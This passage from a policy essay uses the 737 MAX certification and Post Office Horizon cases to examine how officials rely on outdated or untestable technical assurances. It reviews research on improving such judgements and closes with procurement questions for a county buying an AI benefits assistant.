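### Decisions that rested on the old description

A specialist group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, decided how much training pilots of earlier 737s would need before flying the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The House Committee found that Boeing had agreed to discount each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

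At the end of March 2016, as Boeing was approving the stronger MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA group whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. His reason was that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This was a fair description of the original design. In August the group provisionally approved computer-based training without a simulator session. The manual mentioned MCAS only in its list of abbreviations.

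Forkner may not have known about the change when he wrote that email. In November 2016 he told a colleague in a chat message that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. But in January 2017 Forkner again asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the training material, giving the same reason. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

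The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by Courthouse News, found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training "told us they were unaware of the revision". One FAA office therefore relied on the old description while another had the correct information. The flight testers had little reason to tell the training group about the change because, as far as they knew, the group already understood the system.

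The inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the stronger MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) presented its report as a timeline and made no recommendations.

An international panel of regulators reached a similar view in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted in Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). Someone could have read the document on one component carefully without seeing what the whole system could do. The FAA had also left much of the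 assessment to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA could not have properly assessed the work Boeing proposed because of its "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and "limited involvement".

Politicians disagreed about who was to blame. In the House report, Democratic staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Two senior Republicans argued that the timeline showed the FAA had followed its process, using assumptions that it and Boeing now had to reconsider (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing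 737*).

The inspector general's later report partly supports both sides. According to HSToday, it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. If so, the Republicans' defence is not reassuring, because an outdated description could get through the process even when people followed it.

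The original description also had flaws. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The House Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. In 2013, Boeing staff also favoured describing MCAS as part of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

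Passengers remained at risk even after the FAA had an accurate description of the system. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure to follow if the stabiliser moves by itself. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

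### An untestable assurance and an outdated one

The two assurances failed for different reasons, so different questions would have exposed them.

| | Horizon | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The assurance | The system is robust, and nobody can alter accounts remotely | MCAS makes small movements in rare high-speed manoeuvres |
| Was it true at first? | No | Largely |
| Could the people relying on it check it? | Subpostmasters, courts and ministers could not | The FAA could, by asking for the current design |
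| Who had the contrary evidence? | Fujitsu's engineers, and later Post Office managers and lawyers | Boeing's engineers and FAA flight-test staff |
| A question that would have exposed it | How many branches has a bug affected, and who outside Fujitsu has checked? | Has anything changed since you wrote this? |

The Post Office's assurances were false from the start, so asking it whether anything had changed would have achieved little. A sceptical minister needed someone independent with access to Fujitsu's records and staff. The Post Office eventually hired outside investigators, but they depended on it for documents.

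Members of the FAA's training group had the expertise to understand a change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and colleagues in their own agency knew that MCAS had changed, so the group did not need an outside investigator. Perhaps they did not ask because the description they had was specific, came from a qualified person and had once been accurate. Officials may be more likely to question a vague word like "robust" than a precise figure that is two years old.

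### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel with the 737 MAX is an AI product that keeps its name when the vendor replaces the model inside it. Suppose nearly all the letters in the county's test were right, so the county decided that caseworkers need only two minutes to check each one. After the vendor replaces the model, the county has to reconsider both the test result and the checking time. The FAA apparently had no reliable way to connect a change in MCAS with the training decision that depended on it. A county could have the same problem if the vendor sends its update notice to the IT department but the benefits manager sets the checking time.

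Horizon's remote-access problem also applies to hosted AI assistants. Vendors can normally change these systems remotely, which is often useful, but if a letter turns out to be wrong, the county needs to know who could have changed the system and whether the logs would show it. Much like a subpostmaster, a resident disputing the letter sees one unexplained error, while the vendor's records may contain hundreds like it.

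Changes to an AI model are harder to describe than changes to MCAS. Boeing could have told the FAA about the most important change in one sentence, because engineers had chosen the new limit. Nobody chooses each behaviour of a new AI model, so an honest vendor could tell the county that the model had changed without knowing that it now handles students' benefits less accurately.

However, such a change is much easier to test for in an AI system. The county can run its old test cases through the new model in an afternoon and have caseworkers check the answers over the following days, whereas repeating a programme of test flights would have been expensive for the FAA.

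Horizon's bugs were mistakes in a program, and an engineer who found one could explain what the program should have done, but a language model can invent an eligibility rule while all its software runs as intended. An English court could therefore correctly presume that the computer was operating properly and still not know whether a letter containing that rule was true.

Air crashes are also much more visible than most errors in public administration. Two crashes in five months led to several investigations within two years. Subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures for nearly two decades before the High Court ruled in their favour, and they had far more reason to complain than a family that loses a small benefit and assumes the decision was right. Both cases are famous because the assurances failed so badly, so they can't show how often technical assurances fail. Officials also accept many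 assurances that turn out to be true and never lead to an inquiry.

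## What has been shown to correct these judgements

Experiments on correcting these judgements have measured how strongly officials respond to evidence, how willing they are to use AI, and how often people accept a wrong answer. None of those described here measured whether officials then approved the right AI systems. The usual advice to governments, such as to test a product on their own cases, is supported by good arguments but very little measurement.

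### Showing officials the size of a failure

An official can know a system's failure rate and still give it too little weight. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied this problem with public programmes rather than AI. They asked 191 officials in 22 US federal agencies how much each of several hypothetical programmes could cost and still be worth funding. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme improved the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advert. They varied these features at random, so some versions had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

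They then calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in an official's valuation for each 1 per cent change in impact. With an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so ten times the impact multiplied their valuation by only about 2.1 (10^0.33).

Two simple aids made officials more sensitive to impact. When they saw two versions of a programme side by side, the elasticity of their valuations to impact rose by 0.26, to 0.59, so ten times the impact raised valuations 3.9 times. When a calculator showed them the yearly cost per person helped, the elasticity rose by 0.20, to 0.53, so ten times the impact raised valuations 3.4 times. Officials could have worked out the calculator's figure themselves, so their low sensitivity was at least partly due to the difficulty of the sum. In a similar experiment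 with 500 members of the public, the elasticity started lower, at 0.21, and the gains roughly doubled when people had both aids together.

Only 13 per cent of the invited officials took part, and no real money was at stake. A higher elasticity does not always mean better judgement, since an official may have good reasons to value a small programme. A feature is also easier to notice when it is the only difference between two versions of a programme than when it is one of dozens of differences between two real products.

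The county could still copy both aids cheaply. Its board would see "700 wrong letters in every 10,000, costing about $140,000" instead of "93 per cent correct", next to the same figures for a rival product or for the county's own staff. This would help when briefings omit or understate a number, but not when nobody has measured it or the vendor measured it on easy questions.

Who receives the evidence also matters. *How Do Organizations Learn?* (Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, 2026) reports a field experiment at the World Bank in which either senior or junior staff received research findings on generative AI. The findings spread further when senior staff received them, but changing people's beliefs about the evidence's credibility had no detectable effect. A county analyst with good test results may therefore need a senior colleague to pass them on.

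Some evidence suggests that officials act on what they learn. *How Research Affects Policy* reports that Brazilian mayors changed their beliefs when they heard the results of evaluations, and gave more weight to larger studies. Telling them about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made them 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the research was favourable. A mayor who has already announced an AI system may find it harder to act on a bad result.

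### Asking officials to explain the system first

Writing out how a system works is meant to correct the illusion of explanatory depth, but later studies have not reproduced the finding by Fernbach and colleagues that it also moderates people's views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried to reproduce it three times, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and published their plans before collecting the data. Participants again said they understood less after explaining a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the knowledge illusion does not reduce policy and political extremism*, ran three more studies and found no reduction in extremism either.

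A drop in false confidence could still be useful in the county. A purchasing officer who realizes they can't explain what happens between the search and the letter could ask the vendor. No one has tested whether officials would ask, or whether they would act on the answer.

Crawford and Ruscio reproduced an older finding that people who give reasons for a belief come to hold it more strongly. Requiring officials to justify an approval on a form may therefore make them surer of it. If the county wants both a justification and an explanation of how the assistant works, it should probably ask for the explanation before anyone has taken a position.

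### Training

Training changes officials' attitudes to AI, and the direction depends on what the trainers teach. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite bureaucrats in Pakistan to AI workshops. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and raised the funding they gave to digitisation. A separate random assignment to "AI fairness activism" lowered both. Citizens also rated the officials' efforts higher after the AI training, particularly in land disputes, and lower after the activism.

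In 2021, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered a plan, *Training Policymakers in AI*, to teach 100 deputy ministers about the benefits of AI and another 100 about its harms, while a third 100 would receive no training. The main outcomes were to be how useful the officials thought AI was and what policies they made. Neither outcome shows whether an official can tell a good system from a bad one, because teaching officials to like or fear AI will raise or lower their approval of good and bad systems alike.

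The most encouraging result comes from a study of people who use AI rather than approve it. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, some of whom received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches the country's statutes and rulings. One group received the assistant and training in using it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third took only the general course.

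Judges trained on the assistant used it about four times as much as judges who had the assistant but took the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is hard to spot, and gave it more text to improve or summarise. Courts in districts with a median share of these judges resolved an estimated 6.3 per cent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

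This looks like better-placed trust, because the judges moved towards tasks where they could easily check the result. County caseworkers might benefit from the same kind of training. But the judges were not deciding whether to buy JudgeGPT, and the training also made them more favourable to AI in judicial work. An official who attends a vendor's user training before the purchase may become keener on the product without learning more about its error rate.

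Lower trust in AI does not necessarily mean better judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 members of the public played the part of a language model in training, while 133 others received different material about AI. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 points against 51.4, but trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations. The reported results don't show whether participants became better at recognising which answers to trust.

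Learning to judge evidence may help officials more than learning about AI. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes a programme that taught deputy ministers statistical methods, and Toma and Bell report that the programme increased their demand for evidence. An official can assess much of the vendor's evidence by asking how many letters the vendor tested and who chose them, without knowing how a network computes its next word.

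### Explanations and sources

Vendors often offer explanations of an AI's answers as a safeguard against mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both.

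| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 per cent | 78.2 per cent |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 per cent | 82.8 per cent |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 per cent | 68.2 per cent |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

In the first row, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative than this result.

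Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, this can increase the share of correct final answers, because people reject fewer good ones. But people also catch fewer errors, which is a problem for a caseworker whose job is to catch them. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong, 65 per cent of participants who saw only an answer were likely to ask one, compared with 28 per cent of those who also saw an explanation.

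Providing sources worked better, lowering agreement with the AI's wrong answers by 10 points, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent of the time for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may also be more careful in general. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and a buyer can't assume the same of the sources another AI system provides.

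Other research is more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations improve task performance when people work with AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The county would probably do better to show each letter beside the handbook passages it relies on, with the income limit highlighted, than to add a paragraph about why the letter is right. Caseworkers would still miss any rule that the search had failed to find.

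### Trials on the buyer's own cases

A trial on the buyer's own cases measures the failure rate, so officials don't have to rely on their beliefs about it, and the argument for a trial doesn't depend on changing how they think. A trial addresses lucky demonstrations, vendors' private test data and most mistaken beliefs about models, because a wrong letter counts as an error whatever the official thinks produced it.

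The White House budget office already advises federal agencies to test AI before they award a contract, to keep monitoring it, and to use test data that the vendor can't access, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Chile's national digital agency built a "sandbox", a separate environment for checking vendors' claims before full use, according to *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing. The partnership doesn't report how many claims failed the check.

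A trial can easily measure the wrong thing. The partnership also praises an American health agency whose chatbot cut the time to create a support ticket from 20 minutes to one. That is a real saving if the tickets are right, but measuring time doesn't show whether the tickets are right.

Trials can also miss errors that affect a small group. If students make up 5 per cent of the county's cases, a random sample of 300 cases contains about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 letters were right, the assistant could be failing on up to about 18 per cent of students' cases (at 95 per cent confidence). The county could add 100 student cases and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. If every letter were right, that limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

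The people who will check the letters should take part. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. The county should therefore record its caseworkers' results separately for when the assistant is right and when it is wrong, because a combined average would not show how many errors they catch.

Correcting these judgements mainly takes skilled staff time. The federal audit office found that agencies struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation, partly because AI systems vary so much, according to Biometric Update. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), by Britain's Government Digital Service, reports similar trouble with a government programme of AI pilots. Teams found it hard to produce early evidence of value, moving beyond pilots was slow and took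 a lot of staff time, and departments repeated one another's work. Officials can also carry on despite a bad result, as the FAA did with its crash estimate for the 737 MAX.

### Independent testers and reviewers with a veto

An outside tester has less reason than the vendor to choose a flattering test, unless the vendor selects and pays the tester. The tester also needs direct access to the deployed system. Without it, the tester would depend on the vendor for evidence, as the Post Office's investigators depended on the Post Office.

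Government testing institutes have the skills and sometimes the access, but they mostly test models. If an institute found that a model was easy to trick into revealing private data, that would be a good reason for the county to refuse an assistant built on it. A favourable report would be weaker grounds for approval, because the institute hasn't seen the county's handbook, the vendor's search or the permissions on the case files. Counties that use the same benefits rules could share a tester for those parts, which would also reduce the repeated work found in Britain.

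Officials also often can't recognise an evasive answer, and a technical reviewer addresses that weakness. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) lists access to subject matter experts among the main challenges for federal agencies buying AI. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a purchase, which some of the city reviewers described earlier lacked.

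Nobody seems to have compared bodies with and without such a reviewer. One predictable problem is that reviewers can't stop a free tool or a new feature in old software if they don't hear about it, and they may hear about a formal purchase only when it is nearly complete. The Australian government's purchasing marketplace includes model contract clauses and AI guidance, but the Open Contracting Partnership reports that agencies still often bring in their procurement and technical teams too late.

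A reviewer may also reject too many systems, because people will blame the reviewer for a bad system but not for a good one the county never bought. The partnership found that cautious approval processes often slow even low-risk projects. Requiring the reviewer to write down the expected failure rate and the consequences of failure would make needless refusals easier to challenge.

### Notice and retesting when the model changes

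A test result can go out of date, as the FAA's description of MCAS did. A contract can require the vendor to notify the buyer of changes and let the buyer test the new version before adopting it. The federal clause on material changes is a start, but it lets the contractor decide which changes are material.

A simpler trigger would protect the county better. The vendor would give 30 days' notice of any new model version or any change to the instructions, search or filters, and the county would keep using the old version until it had rerun its test cases. The notice should go to the benefits manager as well as the IT department.

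Each check of 300 letters takes 25 hours, so four model changes a year would require 100 hours of checking. A sample of that size would probably reveal a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent but could easily miss a rise from 5 to 6. A vendor with hundreds of customers may also refuse to keep an old version running for one county, or charge for it. The clause needs an exception for security repairs, with testing afterwards. A developer may retire a model whatever the vendor has promised, and the county then needs the right to leave the contract without a penalty.

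### Fixes that the vendor's control rules out

Buyers sometimes hope to correct a faulty system after buying it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for an early warning system, which predicts which students will not finish their programmes so that advisers can help them. Colleges usually buy such systems and can't change the model inside. The researchers built a replica from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and treated it as a vendor's sealed product. They then applied six published methods for making its predictions fairer without changing the model, mostly by adjusting its scores.

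The methods moved errors between groups but did not consistently reduce the disparities. One method made the system almost equally accurate for men and women who succeeded, by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the share of struggling women whom the system failed to flag rose from 56 to 84 per cent, and the share of struggling men from 41 to 73 per cent. This would have looked like an improvement on a dashboard that showed only the system's accuracy for people who succeeded.

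Two methods went wrong because the researchers' setup treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The college had fewer international students than domestic ones, but the system already predicted success for a larger share of the international students. One method raised their predictions further, and the share of struggling international students who went unflagged rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Another method made the groups' predictions more equal by flagging about half of all students, but advisers could handle only 8 to 25 per cent.

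McConvey and colleagues tested a replica because they could not test the college's real system, and their exact figures may not apply to that system or to other colleges. But the buyer's position was realistic, and the replica was probably easier to correct than many commercial products because the researchers had balanced its training data. They also cite research showing that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate poorly.

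The county would have the same difficulty with its assistant's model. It can correct its handbook, withdraw a permission or give caseworkers more time, but it can't retrain a model that handles students' cases badly. It therefore has to find such a fault before it signs, while it can still choose another product.

### Institutions or knowledge

One could object that this is too much to expect of officials. Few health ministers could evaluate a drug trial, and they don't need to, because a regulator does it for them. On this view, governments should create testing bodies, standard contracts and review boards, and stop worrying about officials' own judgements. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* similarly tells procurement officers that they "do not need to know it all or decide it all", because project and technology teams share the work.

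The evidence mostly favours testing AI systems over training officials. No training programme described here has been shown to make officials better at choosing between systems, while a trial with a fixed pass mark could stop a bad purchase even if the official wrongly believed that the assistant looked its answers up. A testing rule can also stay in place after the officials leave. A county that can afford either a course for 50 managers or one tester with a veto over purchases should probably hire the tester.

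But institutions depend on officials to recognise a product as AI, decide whether it is high-impact, and realise that a vendor's "service improvement" notice means the old test no longer applies. The FAA was an expert institution, but its training group still relied on an outdated description. Many public bodies also have no tester to call. The partnership concedes that some of its advice might seem "wildly impossible" to its readers.

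Officials therefore need to know only the system's parts, who can change each one, and which answers mean they should consult someone with more expertise.

### Questions for the county's assistant

Before approving the benefits assistant, the county could ask the vendor and its own staff these questions. A stopping answer delays approval until someone fixes the problem. The 2 per cent limit is this county's break-even rate, so another county would set its own.

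| Part of the system | Question | Answer that should stop the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | In a trial on our own cases, how many letters were still wrong after caseworkers had checked them? | "We haven't measured that", or more than 2 per cent |
| Model | Which version will write our letters, and can we test the next one before it replaces this one? | "You will always have the latest version automatically" |
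| Instructions and filters | Who can change them, and what happens if a resident mentions violence at home? | The vendor can change them without notice, or nobody has tried such a message |
| Handbook and search | What does the assistant do when the search finds no relevant rule? | It writes a letter anyway |
| Tools | Which records can the assistant change without a person's confirmation? | Any record that affects a resident's benefits |
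| Hosting and logs | Who can read what residents type, how long does the host keep it, and may anyone train a model on it? | The contract sets no limits |
| Caseworkers' review | What share of deliberately planted errors do caseworkers catch in the time they will have? | "A person checks every letter" |
| Switching off | Who in the county can stop the assistant today, and who would write the letters tomorrow? | Nobody |
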